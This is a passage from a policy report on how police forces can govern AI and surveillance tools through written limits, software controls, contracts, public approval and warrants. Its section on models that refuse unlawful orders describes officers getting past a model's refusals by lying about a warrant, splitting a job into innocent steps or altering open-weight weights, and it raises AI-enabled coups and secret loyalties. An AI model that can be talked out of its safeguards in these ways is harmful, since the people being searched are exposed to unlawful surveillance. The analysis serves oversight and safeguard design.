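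| Data and results that may not leave | "Share only with trusted partners." | "No prompt, file or answer goes outside the force unless the recipient is on the published list and the transfer carries a case number and a listed offence." |

### Writing limits on tasks and people

A list of forbidden tasks soon goes out of date, because police can put a model to a new use just by writing a new prompt. A list of permitted tasks works better because it forbids everything else. The City of Austin's *Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Act* (2026), a draft resolution that went before the city council in February, takes this approach. It requires "an exclusive list of the authorized uses" for each surveillance tool and its data. A short list of permanent bans is still useful, because it stops a police chief from later adding the worst tasks to the permitted list.

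Limits on police AI are safer when they name the prohibited result rather than the technique. The AI company Veritone's Track tool can identify people by body size, hair, clothing and accessories. It uses no biometric data, so it falls outside most laws on police identification technology, according to The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move*. A ban on "identifying or following a person in video" would cover Track.

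Austin's draft may also miss AI models. It exempts "standard business software", such as word processors, and systems for searching the city's own records. A police department could argue that a chatbot that reads its case files fits either exemption. The Policing Project's model law avoids this problem by listing what a system does, including "summarizing, locating, and/or analyzing evidence".

Limits on people are harder to write. A force can't keep a list of protesters and journalists to protect without creating the database they would fear, so the limit should govern how officers choose whom to search for. The New Orleans Police Department's draft policy, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, has some good wording for this. Police may not use face recognition to monitor and identify people at "public gatherings or political rallies", except as the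 policy provides, and may use it to help locate someone only in listed circumstances. These include a valid arrest warrant and, in investigations of certain crimes, approval from a lieutenant or someone more senior. A reviewer can look up either one, although the lieutenant may be under the same pressure to solve the case as the investigating officers.

Even a clear rule needs records that show whether police followed it. During the George Floyd protests in 2020, San Francisco police had access to a business district's cameras for eight days. They said they had never looked, but documents and testimony showed that an officer had viewed the network repeatedly, according to EFF, a digital rights group that sued over the access. A court threw out the case, and EFF lost its appeal, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

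A search meant to help victims can end up harming them. When a complainant hands over her phone, the request should name the suspect's account and the relevant dates, so that the model does not need to process the rest.

### Writing limits on decisions and sharing

A requirement for a "human in the loop" can be met by someone who clicks "approve" two hundred times a shift. OpenAI rules out automated findings that a person meets the legal standard for arrest or surveillance, and it acknowledges that human reviewers may defer to a system or lack the time to assess its output. A testable limit therefore requires evidence that the reviewer checked the output.

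The Policing Project distinguishes checks by an officer, such as confirming a licence plate before stopping the car, from checks by a specialist, such as a forensic examiner seeing whether they would independently reach the same result on a face match. An officer's check is enough where comparing the output with the source takes seconds, but a face match or a translation needs someone with the skill to spot the error.

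AI agents need an extra limit. An agent told to trace a suspect's movements may also search for his brother, his girlfriend and the owner of a car he borrowed, although no officer has decided to investigate them. A force can require the agent to stop and ask before it runs a query on anyone the request didn't name.

Limits on sharing have to cover search results as well as access. Clearview AI, which sells face searches against billions of images scraped from the web, forbids police customers from sharing their access with other agencies, but its software let them export results easily. In 2023 the company said it would restrict exports, but a Texas officer appears to have kept sharing results by pasting images into emails, as MacMillan (2024) reported in the Washington Post.

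Police can also share data as payment or through their system settings. Milwaukee police considered giving software companies 2.5 million jail booking photos in exchange for search licences worth $24,000, according to The Marshall Project. San Francisco police gave agencies outside California direct access to licence plate data, possibly because someone had set the permissions wrongly.

### What the EU bans outright

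Article 5 of the EU's AI Act sets a legal minimum for the list of tasks that are never allowed. Since 2 February 2025, it has forbidden police to use AI to:

- predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits;
- build or expand a face recognition database by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or CCTV;
- sort individuals by their biometric data to infer race, political opinions, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation, with an exception for some labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired data;
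- identify people in public places from their biometrics in real time, with three exceptions.

The exceptions to the last ban cover searches for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; specific and imminent threats to life, or a genuine terrorist threat; and suspects in listed serious crimes. Police can use these exceptions only where national law allows it, and normally only after a judge or an independent authority approves. The Act's general bans on harmful manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people and social scoring also apply to police.

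These bans are narrower than they sound. A tool may still support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts. The Act regulates face searches of recorded footage as high-risk but does not ban them. Its ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and schools, so it does not apply to police interviews. However, the Act counts work done on behalf of the police as law enforcement, so a force can't avoid the ban on live identification by having a contractor run the cameras. American cities have had trouble with this kind of workaround.

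### Borrowing another body's tool

San Francisco banned its departments from using face recognition in 2019. In 2020 and 2021 its police asked outside agencies for at least five searches, according to MacMillan. Two officers asked a fusion centre, an office where agencies pool intelligence, and one of them also asked the police in neighbouring Daly City. The searches returned no matches. In one stabbing case a colleague recognised the suspect from an ordinary alert, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Addendum to Annual Surveillance Report* (2023). A later Biometric Update article, *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*, reported six admitted violations.

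The wording of the ban may have contributed. The San Francisco Administrative Code forbids departments to use face recognition, or information obtained from it, "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". An officer could read that as not covering another agency's software. The police department held its first training on the law 14 months after it took effect. A bulletin in January 2021 then confirmed that officers could not use results from organizations outside the city either.

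A police spokesman admitted that the requests had broken the ordinance, but the city imposed no consequences on the department. Secure Justice, a nonprofit, sued in 2024 over what it called wider violations, and the case was still open in autumn 2025. The five requests had become public partly because the police must report every year on their surveillance technology. In July 2026 the city's supervisors voted 7–4 for a 362-page ordinance that, among other changes, cut the city's audit of that technology from once a year to once every five years (Mission Local, 2026).

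Austin's ban, passed in June 2020, was better written. It covered "information obtained" from face recognition and allowed exceptions only for imminent danger, with the city manager's approval. But Austin officers still received at least 13 sets of results from police in Leander, a nearby suburb. They had explicitly asked for at least six of these, and it isn't clear whether anyone had asked for the others. Most of the searches came from one Leander officer, whose name circulated in Austin as someone who could help. Some searches produced apparent matches, and at least two of the men identified were awaiting trial in May 2024.

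Austin police said that nobody had authorised the searches and that they would investigate. In April 2026 the council passed a broader surveillance ordinance 10–0, according to Y'ALL, City Hall (2026), a site that tracks council votes. The draft resolution behind it requires council approval before a department uses a technology "or the information it provides" in a new way, and before it agrees to share either with an outside body. A favour arranged by email would hardly count as an agreement, so the first requirement would have covered Leander.

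A 2022 New Orleans ordinance limited police face recognition to certain violent crimes and required trained examiners at a state facility to oversee it. These safeguards were designed for searches run by the police. From 2023, though, officers received live alerts on their phones from Project NOLA, a private nonprofit run by a former police officer. Its network of about 200 face recognition cameras sent an alert and a location when it detected someone on a wanted list. The alerts played a part in dozens of arrests, according to The Marshall Project.

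The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, suspended the alerts in April 2025 after concluding that they probably broke the ordinance. Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash* describes how she then asked the council to allow them. The proposal's sponsor withdrew it in August, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025).

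The suspension seems to have had little effect. Officers were still sending photos to Project NOLA in November 2025, according to Stanley's article for the American Civil Liberties Union, *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (2026). That month, Project NOLA's director told a detective he had reactivated her account. Matthew Wollenweber, the privacy researcher who obtained the emails, filed a complaint against the officers. The department dismissed it, saying a request to Project NOLA was not a "use" of face recognition. Wollenweber also said Project NOLA's staff had looked up arrestees' associates on social media and added their pictures to the watch list.

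If a request doesn't count as a use, a limit on "using" a tool binds only the person who operates it. The limit therefore has to bar officers from asking for, accepting or acting on anything that their own force would not be allowed to produce, whoever runs the tool. The Policing Project's model law covers most of this, because it defines use as operating or accessing an AI system "or data derived therefrom", regardless of who owns the system. That definition would miss San Francisco's requests, which produced no data, so asking should count as use too.

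This rule has a drawback. Mike Sena, who runs the fusion centre that serves San Francisco, made a fair point when he told MacMillan that if he identified a possible murder suspect, "we are not going to just sit on it". Except when life is in immediate danger, an unsolicited result could go to a supervisor outside the investigation, who would decide whether the force could lawfully have run the search itself.

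Austin's ban already covered results, but officers ignored it, so better wording wouldn't have been enough. Public records and anonymous sources revealed the requests. The lending agency, which ran the searches, could have stopped them earlier by asking whether Austin's rules allowed them. A force with a less-restricted model should accept an outside request only if it meets both forces' rules. The risk of evasion is greater with a language model, because an officer can read out its answer over the phone as if it were an ordinary tip.

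*Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reports on a Department of Homeland Security plan to give local police the face recognition technology that immigration agents use. A city rule that covers only what the city buys would not apply to this technology.

### Limits built into the software

A police force can build some limits into its systems so that they apply even if an officer hasn't read the policy. Each of these limits leaves gaps that only a written rule can cover.

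| Limit | What it prevents | What it fails to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Misuse by officers who follow rules, including through other bodies' tools | An officer who ignores it, until someone checks |
| Off by default | Use by staff whom nobody has approved | Misuse by approved staff |
| Scoped tools | Queries to databases that the agent can't reach | Data that an officer pastes in from another screen |
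| Approved projects | Less-restricted use outside a named piece of work | An unrelated request typed inside the project |
| Expiry date | Access that outlasts its purpose | Misuse before the date, or careless renewal |

Scoped tools are the strongest of these limits. The force gives an agent a search function that requires a case number and returns only the records attached to that case, rather than a login to the whole records system. An agent without a face search function can't run a face search, whatever the prompt. However, a narrow scope can hide a real link between two cases, so officers will press for a wider one. The software also can't verify that a search belongs to the case whose number the officer typed.

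Settings need checking too, because a default can undo a limit, as Daybreak's does on some older models.

Expiry dates would have helped in New Orleans. According to Wollenweber, the department never ordered officers to stop using Project NOLA, and the director could restore an account himself. Accounts should close automatically on their expiry date, and only someone outside the investigating unit should be able to reopen them. Under Austin's draft, emergency use must end when the emergency does, and "mere convenience" is not an emergency. A system could enforce part of that by ending emergency access after a day.

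None of these controls would have affected the alerts from Project NOLA, because the police didn't run the system. Officers reached it on their personal phones and by calling, texting and emailing its staff.

### Models that refuse unlawful orders

Limits can also be built into the model itself. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse to act illegally, even when the officials they work for tell them to. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which would break the law for their principals.

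O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an unlawful scheme depends on people willing to carry it out. A police chief who wants to spy on a political rival has to find analysts and officers to do it, and some may refuse or tell someone. If AI agents can do the work, the chief needs far fewer willing people. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore have the law impose duties directly on AI agents, including duties to obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law, without necessarily giving the agents rights. Older proposals of this kind required programmers to translate statutes into code, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language.

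Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider the extreme case, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. They advise developers to include rules against assisting coups in model specifications and government contracts, and to audit models for secret loyalties. They also want governments to ensure that the AI they use doesn't serve partisan interests. The advice about loyalty applies to police forces too, though few of them could stage a coup. A model should not help a chief or mayor use the force against personal opponents.

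A less-restricted model could still follow the law. For example, a developer could let it summarise obscene messages while keeping its refusal to fabricate evidence. Altering an open-weight model might well remove both the refusal to summarise such messages and the refusal to fabricate evidence.

A model could refuse orders that are illegal on any reasonable reading, such as an order to invent a witness statement, and refer arguable ones to a lawyer. The law is often unclear. New Orleans police and their critics, for example, couldn't agree on whether sending a photo to Project NOLA was a "use". Without that referral, a model would have had to take a side.

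A more serious problem is that the model may have only the information the officer types, while the lawfulness of a search may depend on a warrant or on whether the target is the officer's former partner. If the model accepts any claim to have a warrant, an officer can get past it by lying, but rejecting all such claims would block legitimate work. The force could connect the model to court records so that it can look up the warrant, but a simple scoped tool could make the same check without any legal reasoning by the model. An officer can also split an unlawful job into steps that each look innocent. Law-following refusals are therefore best at catching orders that are plainly illegal as written, and much worse at catching an ordinary search made for a private reason.

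Officials could also lose control of a public tool. A developer that decides what the law means when it trains the model is interpreting the law for a public body, though it is a private company that voters can't remove. This is close to the "veto power" that the Pentagon objected to in its dispute with Anthropic. One reply is that officials have no right to an illegal service, and that staff can still do lawful work themselves when a model refuses it. That is a good answer when the refusal is correct, but if a model refuses by mistake during a kidnapping, someone could die.

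An elected body could reduce this problem by approving, with advice from its own lawyers, the list of orders the model must refuse. An independent reviewer, not the officer who gave the order, could then overrule a mistaken refusal. In an emergency, a senior officer could overrule the refusal immediately and justify the decision to the reviewer the next day. However, no one should be able to overrule a refusal to fabricate evidence.

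## Buying the system: public approval and contract terms

How a police force acquires a system largely determines what judges, auditors and elected officials can later find out about it. If the contract forbids officers to mention a tool in court, a judge can't rule on how they used it. If a detective gets the tool through a free trial, there may be no contract, and the force may not know it has the tool. Police forces have made both mistakes before and could repeat either with a less-restricted model.

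### Secrecy agreements for cell-site simulators

Cell-site simulators, often called StingRays after a Harris Corporation product, imitate cell towers. Phones look for a strong signal, so those nearby connect to the simulator and send it their identifying numbers. Officers move the simulator around and compare signal strengths until they find the phone they want. Every other phone in range connects too, so one search can collect location data from hundreds of people, according to the ACLU. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, traced the device to foreign battlefields and found users in at least 23 US states.

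Whenever a local police department wanted to buy a StingRay, Harris told the FBI, which made the department sign a non-disclosure agreement before it could have one. The Federal Communications Commission had made the FBI's involvement a condition of authorising the equipment. Some departments also signed a separate agreement with Harris. Truthout's *The NSA Comes Home* reported that Tucson's agreement barred the city from telling even other government bodies about the device without the company's written consent.

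The FBI's agreement had eleven conditions, and MuckRock's *Full disclosure at last* describes the two that mattered most in court. Police needed the FBI's written approval to disclose anything about the device in a warrant application beyond the evidence it had produced. A judge might therefore learn that a suspect was in a certain building but not how the police knew. The FBI could also ask prosecutors to drop a case if continuing it would reveal details of the technology.

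In 2015 Emmanuel Cabreja, a Baltimore detective, testified that his department had tracked 4,300 phones since 2007 and that the FBI had coached him on what to say in court, according to The Century Foundation's *What's Behind the FBI's Obsessive Stingray Secrecy*. A defence lawyer asked whether the nondisclosure agreement told him to withhold evidence from the state's attorney and the court, even if the court ordered him to produce it, and he said yes. Emptywheel's *Is Stingray Unique or Does All National Security Information Sharing Involve Such* (2015) recounts that the state's attorney at the time had signed that agreement himself. In Gwinnett County, Georgia, a prosecutor believed that his contract with Harris stopped him from revealing the phone-tracking device "even in a court of law", according to a news report quoted in MuckRock's *Nondisclosure agreements with Harris Corp and FBI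 (Gwinnett County Police)*.

The number of cases prosecutors gave up is less clear. In Florida, a man facing years in prison for armed robbery got six months' probation after his lawyer demanded evidence about the StingRay, according to the blog Privacy SOS. The Century Foundation read documents from New York state as suggesting that police there had dropped cases at the FBI's request. The FBI said that dropping a case was a "last resort" and that it had never invoked the provision, according to Techdirt's *FBI Says It Has No Idea Why Law Enforcement Agencies Are Following* (2015). Even if that is accurate, the agreement could have prevented convictions, because a prosecutor who has read the agreement may offer a generous deal before the FBI asks.

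Journalists and civil liberties groups took about eighteen months to get the full text of the six-page agreement. In October 2013 EPIC, a privacy group, won a copy from the FBI with three pages missing and much of the rest blacked out. An FBI official then quoted parts of the agreement in a lawsuit over the Tucson police's records. In September 2014 Tacoma's police released a copy with a legible title, which let MuckRock recognise EPIC's document as the standard form. The Minneapolis Star Tribune obtained six of the conditions that December. The New York Civil Liberties Union got all eleven in 2015 by suing the Erie County sheriff. The judge, Patrick NeMoyer, said the FBI's instructions amounted to concealing the device's existence, capabilities and uses from the public.

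Publication may not have ended the practice. According to the ACLU, state and local police turned to a reseller of Canadian-made equipment after Harris's successor, L3Harris, stopped selling them the devices. When the ACLU asked the FBI in 2021 for any newer agreements, the FBI wouldn't confirm or deny that they existed. Adeline Lee, who worked on the request, pointed out that the FBI had already publicly admitted to using such agreements.

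AI developers have some secrets worth protecting. For example, publishing how a safeguard classifier works would help people get around it. Nathan Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, made a similar concession about StingRays. He told Truthout that non-disclosure agreements could legitimately cover technical details, but objected that Tucson's agreement went much further.

### Free trials and untracked accounts

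Clearview AI, a face search company, bypassed purchasing departments by offering free trials directly to officers. Until early 2020, almost anyone with a police or government email address could get one, usually for 30 days of unlimited searches. The company told officers to "run wild" and encouraged them to try the tool on friends and family.

In 2021 BuzzFeed News published an analysis of leaked data showing that people at 1,803 public bodies had run almost 340,000 of these searches by February 2020. Clearview neither confirmed nor disputed the data, but 337 of the bodies confirmed that their staff had tested or used the tool. Another 69 denied it at first and then found that they were wrong. At one of these, the police department in Chula Vista, California, a captain told the reporters, "Our officers can't sign up for something like that on their own," and later had to correct himself.

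Some trials of Clearview's face recognition software became ordinary investigative work. One officer in Tacoma ran nearly 800 searches during a year-long trial. In Alameda, California, officers kept using the software after the city's elected leaders voted to ban face recognition. In March 2020, Clearview began requiring a superior's approval for a trial and an administrator to monitor use, and it later asked for a case number before each search, though it could have required all of this from the start.

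The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national force, lost track of its paid and trial Clearview accounts, even though it was paying for some of them. It wrongly told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it wasn't using Clearview, according to the Office's *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward* (2021). Clearview's records showed hundreds of searches through at least 19 RCMP accounts.

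The RCMP's purchase request said its two Clearview AI licences were for units that investigate child exploitation. But the RCMP could link only 6% of its searches to those units and couldn't account for 85%, according to The Tyee's *RCMP Fails To Explain How It Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition* (2021). The stated purpose evidently didn't limit officers' searches. Canada's privacy regulator found that the RCMP had broken privacy law by collecting data that Clearview had gathered unlawfully. The RCMP replied that checking a supplier's legal compliance was an unreasonable burden, though it agreed to improve its controls.

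The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers. According to GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), 14 of them used face recognition systems from outside the federal government in criminal investigations, and only one had a way to track which systems its staff used. One agency had to poll its field staff, who answered from memory. Another said its staff used no such systems, then polled them and learned they had run more than 1,000 searches on one.

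Two agencies gave GAO similar reasons for not tracking this. The Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigators said they didn't own the systems, and the Postal Inspection Service said governing use was the owner's job. But a system's owner can't know whether an outside user's search is for a genuine case, so nobody was checking that.

GAO recommended that the 13 agencies without tracking record which outside systems their staff use and then assess the risks. By March 2026, five of the 26 recommendations (two per agency) were still open. Four of those were for the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives and the Drug Enforcement Administration, which were both waiting for a policy that the Department of Justice had put on hold.

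Most of the other agencies managed it with fairly simple measures. Postal inspectors now record the system's name, the date, the employee and the case number. The FBI sends all face recognition purchases through one branch, although it didn't give GAO its risk assessments until June 2025. Four agencies told GAO that they no longer used outside systems or had no plans to. Tracking may have contributed, because tax investigators haven't used an outside system since they began to need a director's approval.

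Officers can start using AI models without hearing from a salesman, because anyone can open a free chatbot account. The Sarasota County Sheriff's Office in Florida found 10,638 matches when someone requested its staff's AI chatbot conversations, according to the public radio station WUSF (2026). That figure doesn't show that anyone broke a rule, but a force should know about use on that scale before it receives a records request.

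### A public vote on a secret product

Officials can also formally approve a purchase without learning much about it. Massive Blue's AI personas are part of a service called Overwatch, which also scans social media for possible suspects. The personas include a shy 14-year-old boy, a pimp, an escort and a college protester.

In 2024 the company's agreement went before the Board of Supervisors of Pinal County, Arizona. The agenda item listed "innovative intelligence reporting powered by AI" and various crime leads, but didn't mention that the software would pose as people. When one supervisor, Kevin Cavanaugh, asked the sheriff's chief deputy to explain the programme, the deputy said, "I can't get into great detail because it's essentially trade secrets," according to Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots*.

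The state's Department of Public Safety paid for the $360,000 contract with a grant to prevent human trafficking, according to Liberty Nation's *Overwatch AI Personas Go Undercover for Cops Online*, which draws on reporting by 404 Media, a technology news site. Criminal Legal News puts the spending at nearly half a million dollars. Grant money weakens the usual check on a purchase, because supervisors have less reason to question a product that costs the county nothing. The grant's purpose also fits poorly with a product that includes a protester persona, although there is no evidence that Pinal County used that persona.

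After six months, the sheriff's office had made no arrests with Overwatch, though it was following a lead in an arson case. Massive Blue wouldn't say how many arrests its product had led to anywhere, saying that disclosure could endanger investigations and victims. In *Massive Blue (Pinal County)*, the county rejected a request from Jason Koebler, a co-founder of 404 Media, for its training materials and other records. Most of what the public knows comes from documents released in response to other requests.

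No arrest credited to Overwatch has come to light since, but police can still buy similar products. In WBUR's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (August 2026), Koebler discussed a company that offers AI personas to police departments across the country. A council that asked for results before renewing such a contract would at least know whether the personas had led to any arrests.

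### Laws that require public approval

Several American cities have laws that require public disclosure of police surveillance tools before officers use them. New York's law differs significantly from the others.

| City and year | What police must do first | Who outside the police can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle, 2017 | Write an impact report and hold public meetings | The city council |
| Oakland, 2018 | Write an impact report and a use policy | The city council, with advice from a privacy commission |
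| New York, 2020 | Publish an impact and use policy 90 days ahead and take comments | Nobody |
| San Diego, 2022 | Write an impact report and a use policy | The city council, with advice from a privacy board |

Oakland's law deals with most of the failures described so far. Police need the council's approval to accept grants or donations for surveillance technology, to acquire it without paying, or to use an existing tool in a new way. The law also voids any later non-disclosure agreement that conflicts with it. On paper, these rules cover a Clearview trial, Massive Blue's grant and the FBI's StingRay form. But no such law helps if officers ignore the council's vote and nobody checks, as happened in neighboring Alameda.

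A less-restricted model would probably count as surveillance technology in Oakland if police used it on case material. The city's definition includes software primarily intended to analyse information that can be linked to a person, although a police lawyer could argue that a general-purpose model isn't "primarily intended" for that. Turning off a model's refusals is arguably a new manner of use, and a council that wants to remove doubt should state in the approval that it counts as one.

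New York's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act requires disclosure but not approval. It also directs the police department's inspector general, part of the city's Department of Investigation, to audit compliance every year. The first audit came out in November 2022 (New York City Department of Investigation, *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD Issues Report Assessing*, 2022).

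By February 2025 the inspector general had issued several reports, and Council Member Yusef Salaam listed their main complaints at a hearing, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Recent reports and ongoing challenges in NYPD's compliance with the POST Act* (2025). According to the reports, the NYPD's policies were vague and gave too little information about who could see the data and how long the department kept it. The department also covered several technologies with one policy, didn't disclose advances in its tools and hadn't addressed recommendations for stronger oversight.

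For example, the New York Police Department maintained that its robot dog, Digidog, needed no policy of its own, according to *New York Police Department flouts technology oversight law, report finds* (2024). A department could similarly argue that a less-restricted AI model needs no separate policy because it is an upgrade to software the department has already disclosed. In 2025 the city council amended the act to require a separate policy for each technology and to give the inspector general more information about what the department uses.

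Albert Fox Cahn, who heads a group that campaigns against police surveillance, still called the act essential to gaining "a modicum of insight" into what the department had bought. That seems fair. Without the act, the inspector general would have had no policies to criticise, but a department that publishes a vague policy can still use the tool.

San Diego, like San Francisco, has loosened its rules. It gave departments a year to get approval for tools they already had, found that there were too many, extended the deadline in 2023 and narrowed the law in 2024.

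Elected bodies sometimes reject police technology contracts. Durham, North Carolina, backed away from a contract for Peregrine, a police data platform, in February 2026 after residents raised concerns at public meetings, WUSF reported. Supervisors in Pima County, Arizona, unanimously rejected a $45 million extension with Axon, which makes Tasers and police AI software. They cited oversight, privacy and cost, and ordered a review of the county's existing Axon contracts, according to Tucson Spotlight's *Pima County rejects $45M Axon contract over AI concerns*. Neither decision needed a special ordinance, since the officials had a contract to vote on and enough information to ask about it.

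### The police case against public approval

Police object that approval is slow and that it reveals their methods. San Diego's backlog supports the complaint about speed. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a council that approved each version separately would always be behind.

It is better for the council to approve a task, a level of restriction and a set of conditions, and let the force change models within those limits after testing. A move to looser safeguards would need new council approval. Emergencies need separate rules, and Seattle and Oakland both let police act before getting approval in urgent cases. But speed is a weak reason to skip approval of a planned purchase that will last for years.

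The argument for keeping police methods secret also has some merit. A suspect who knows that police can track his phone may leave it at home. MuckRock's *Law enforcement divided over releasing StingRay docs* reports that Boston's police refused to release their StingRay paperwork, saying that disclosure would not be in the public interest. A force that used AI personas would have good reason to hide the personas' names, scripts and accounts.

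But a council can decide without those details whether police should use personas at all, how much to pay and who will check the conversations. An auditor can examine the sensitive parts in private, and a judge can seal them. The StingRay agreements went wrong because they kept the information from judges too, and the risk of tipping off criminals can't justify that.

### A contract checklist for a less-restricted model

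Most police forces have little bargaining power with a large AI developer. A force of forty officers can't rewrite a standard contract, but a state purchasing office or a group of forces might be able to. The FBI got dozens of agencies to accept its terms through a single standard form, and a good form could spread the same way. The wordings below are starting points for a lawyer, and an "any lawful use" term does not replace them.

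1. **No secrecy from courts or auditors.** "Nothing in this contract limits what either party may tell a court, a prosecutor, an auditor or the elected body. The supplier may ask a judge to seal technical details." This answers the StingRay agreements. The defence should get its information through the court, under the ordinary rules of evidence. A force should walk away from a supplier that refuses this clause.

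2. **Audit rights.** "The force's independent reviewer may inspect the system's settings and access records, and may test it, on ten days' notice." An independent reviewer is someone outside the chain of command of the officers who use the system. Pinal County's supervisors could only ask the sheriff's staff, who wouldn't answer. The right should extend to subcontractors, since a supplier may have no access to the model's settings itself.

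3. **Ownership of logs.** "The force owns all records of its use. The supplier will export them in full on request and before the contract ends, and may not delete them without written permission." The Canadian regulator had to use Clearview's records because the RCMP's were so poor, and another company might have refused to share them. Criminal Legal News also asks whether detectives could leave some of Overwatch's messages out of the record. Ownership settles who can demand the logs but not who should hold them, which needs its own rule. If the developer offers zero data retention, the force must make its own complete copy, or there will be nothing to own.

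4. **Notice of changes.** "The supplier will give 30 days' written notice before it changes the model, loosens any safeguard or alters a default setting. Each notice will name the layer affected." New York's robot dog shows how a department can treat new technology as covered by an old policy. The clause also answers loose defaults like Daybreak's on some older models. The supplier should be free to tighten a safeguard at once, because it may need to stop an attack.

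5. **Resellers and embedded models.** "The supplier will name every AI model in the product, its developer and any safeguard loosened for this customer. These terms bind every reseller and subcontractor." Police changed suppliers when Harris's successor left the market, and the public still doesn't know what secrecy terms came with the new equipment. The FBI's trouble in verifying the AI inside commercial products is a further reason for the clause.

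6. **No free trials outside the rules.** "The supplier will not open any account, paid or free, for the force's staff without the contract manager's written approval. Trials follow the same limits and logging as paid use." Clearview's trials are the obvious reason. The clause binds only the company that signs it, so the force also needs a register of outside systems like the postal inspectors' and should block unapproved services on its devices. It should ask the same of other agencies that run searches for it. The US Park Police once asked a state agency for a face search, and the agency ran it on a free trial.

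7. **An end date.** "This contract and all less-restricted access end after twelve months unless the elected body votes to renew them, having seen figures on use, results and misuse." Lawyers call this a sunset clause. It would have forced Pinal County to consider what it had got for its money. Police contracts often run much longer. Rialto, California, approved a nine-year, $14.3 million deal with Axon that includes AI tools, according to IE Community News' *Drone Policing Coming to Rialto as City OKs $14.3 Million Axon AI*. A long contract can make sense for Tasers, which change slowly. If a supplier insists on one for the whole package, the force can put the less-restricted model in a separate annex that expires each year, with no penalty for letting it lapse.

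## Authorising each use before it happens

A council vote and a contract settle whether a police force may have a less-restricted model, but someone must still decide each time whether a detective may use it on a particular person. That could be the detective, a supervisor, a lawyer or a judge. The best evidence on how well each of them prevents misuse comes from wiretapping and from the FBI's searches of intelligence data.

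### Who can approve a use

The table runs from the weakest form of approval to the strongest. The delays are rough estimates for a request that isn't urgent.

| Who approves | Delay | What it catches | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer, by typing a reason | A minute or two | Searches made by accident or habit | An officer who lies or misreads the rule |
| A supervisor | Minutes to hours | Searches unconnected to a case | A weak search that might solve the case |
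| A police lawyer | Hours, sometimes days | Mistakes about the law | Facts the officer left out |
| A judge | Hours for a simple warrant, longer for a wiretap | Thin evidence and requests that are too broad | Facts the police left out |
| A minister and a judicial commissioner (UK) | Probably days | Requests that are lawful but unwise, or the reverse | Facts the agency left out |

Requiring officers to type a reason for each use is a weak safeguard. Officers using licence plate readers have often entered only "investigation", though the requirement does make an honest officer think first. A supervisor knows the case and can spot an unrelated search, but usually wants the case solved as much as the officer does. A police lawyer is better at catching a misread rule, but also works for the force.

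A judge is independent but normally hears only from the police, because telling the suspect would ruin the search. Even a judge's approval, the strongest kind, therefore depends on the police giving a full account of the facts.

### US wiretap law

The federal wiretap law of 1968 is the most complete American model of prior approval, because it also controls what officers do after a judge approves a wiretap. A senior prosecutor must authorise the application before it reaches the judge. The judge must then find probable cause to believe that someone is committing an offence on the statute's list and that the wiretap will pick up conversations about it.

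The police must also show necessity by explaining which ordinary methods they have tried, or why those methods would probably fail or be too dangerous. This requirement suits less-restricted models well. The expense of paying people to listen to a wiretap discourages casual use. An AI model removes most of that expense, so a rule has to discourage casual use instead.

Once a wiretap starts, officers must minimise what they collect. If a suspect's daughter picks up the phone to talk about school, the officers should stop listening, though they may check back to see whether the conversation has changed. An AI agent could follow a similar rule by closing a record as soon as it turns out to belong to the wrong person.

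A wiretap order lasts at most 30 days and ends earlier if the police obtain what they were seeking. Each extension requires a new application. The judge can ask for progress reports, and people named in the order normally receive notice within 90 days after it ends. A defendant can ask a court to exclude evidence from an unlawful wiretap.

Judges refuse very few wiretap applications. Critics take that as a sign of rubber-stamping, but the paperwork and the prosecutor's review probably stop many weak requests before a judge sees them. The refusal rate can't show whether the critics are right, because nobody counts the applications police decided not to make.

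### Double approval in the UK

Under the UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister must decide that an interception warrant is necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must approve the decision before the warrant takes effect. For police hacking of phones and computers, a chief constable normally takes the minister's place, so the arrangement is directly relevant to a force that wants to use a cyber model on a suspect's device.

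Of the two approvers, the minister answers to Parliament for the policy, and the commissioner has no stake in the investigation. Critics point out that the commissioner reviews the minister's reasoning using the same principles a court uses to review a government decision, which can mean deferring to the minister. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can take the request to the head commissioner.

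In urgent cases the warrant can take effect before the commissioner sees it. The commissioner must then decide within three working days and, if they refuse, can order the agency to destroy what it collected. Double approval takes two senior people's time, so it makes sense only for the most intrusive requests.

### The FBI's searches under Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. They also collect the messages and calls of Americans who contact those foreigners. The FBI receives part of this data, and its staff can search it for an American's name, phone number or email address.

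This is a close precedent for police use of AI agents, because it governs who may search data the government already holds, and when. A search is lawful only if its purpose is to find foreign intelligence, specific facts suggest that it will, and the search term is no broader than it needs to be. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the detailed rules each year.

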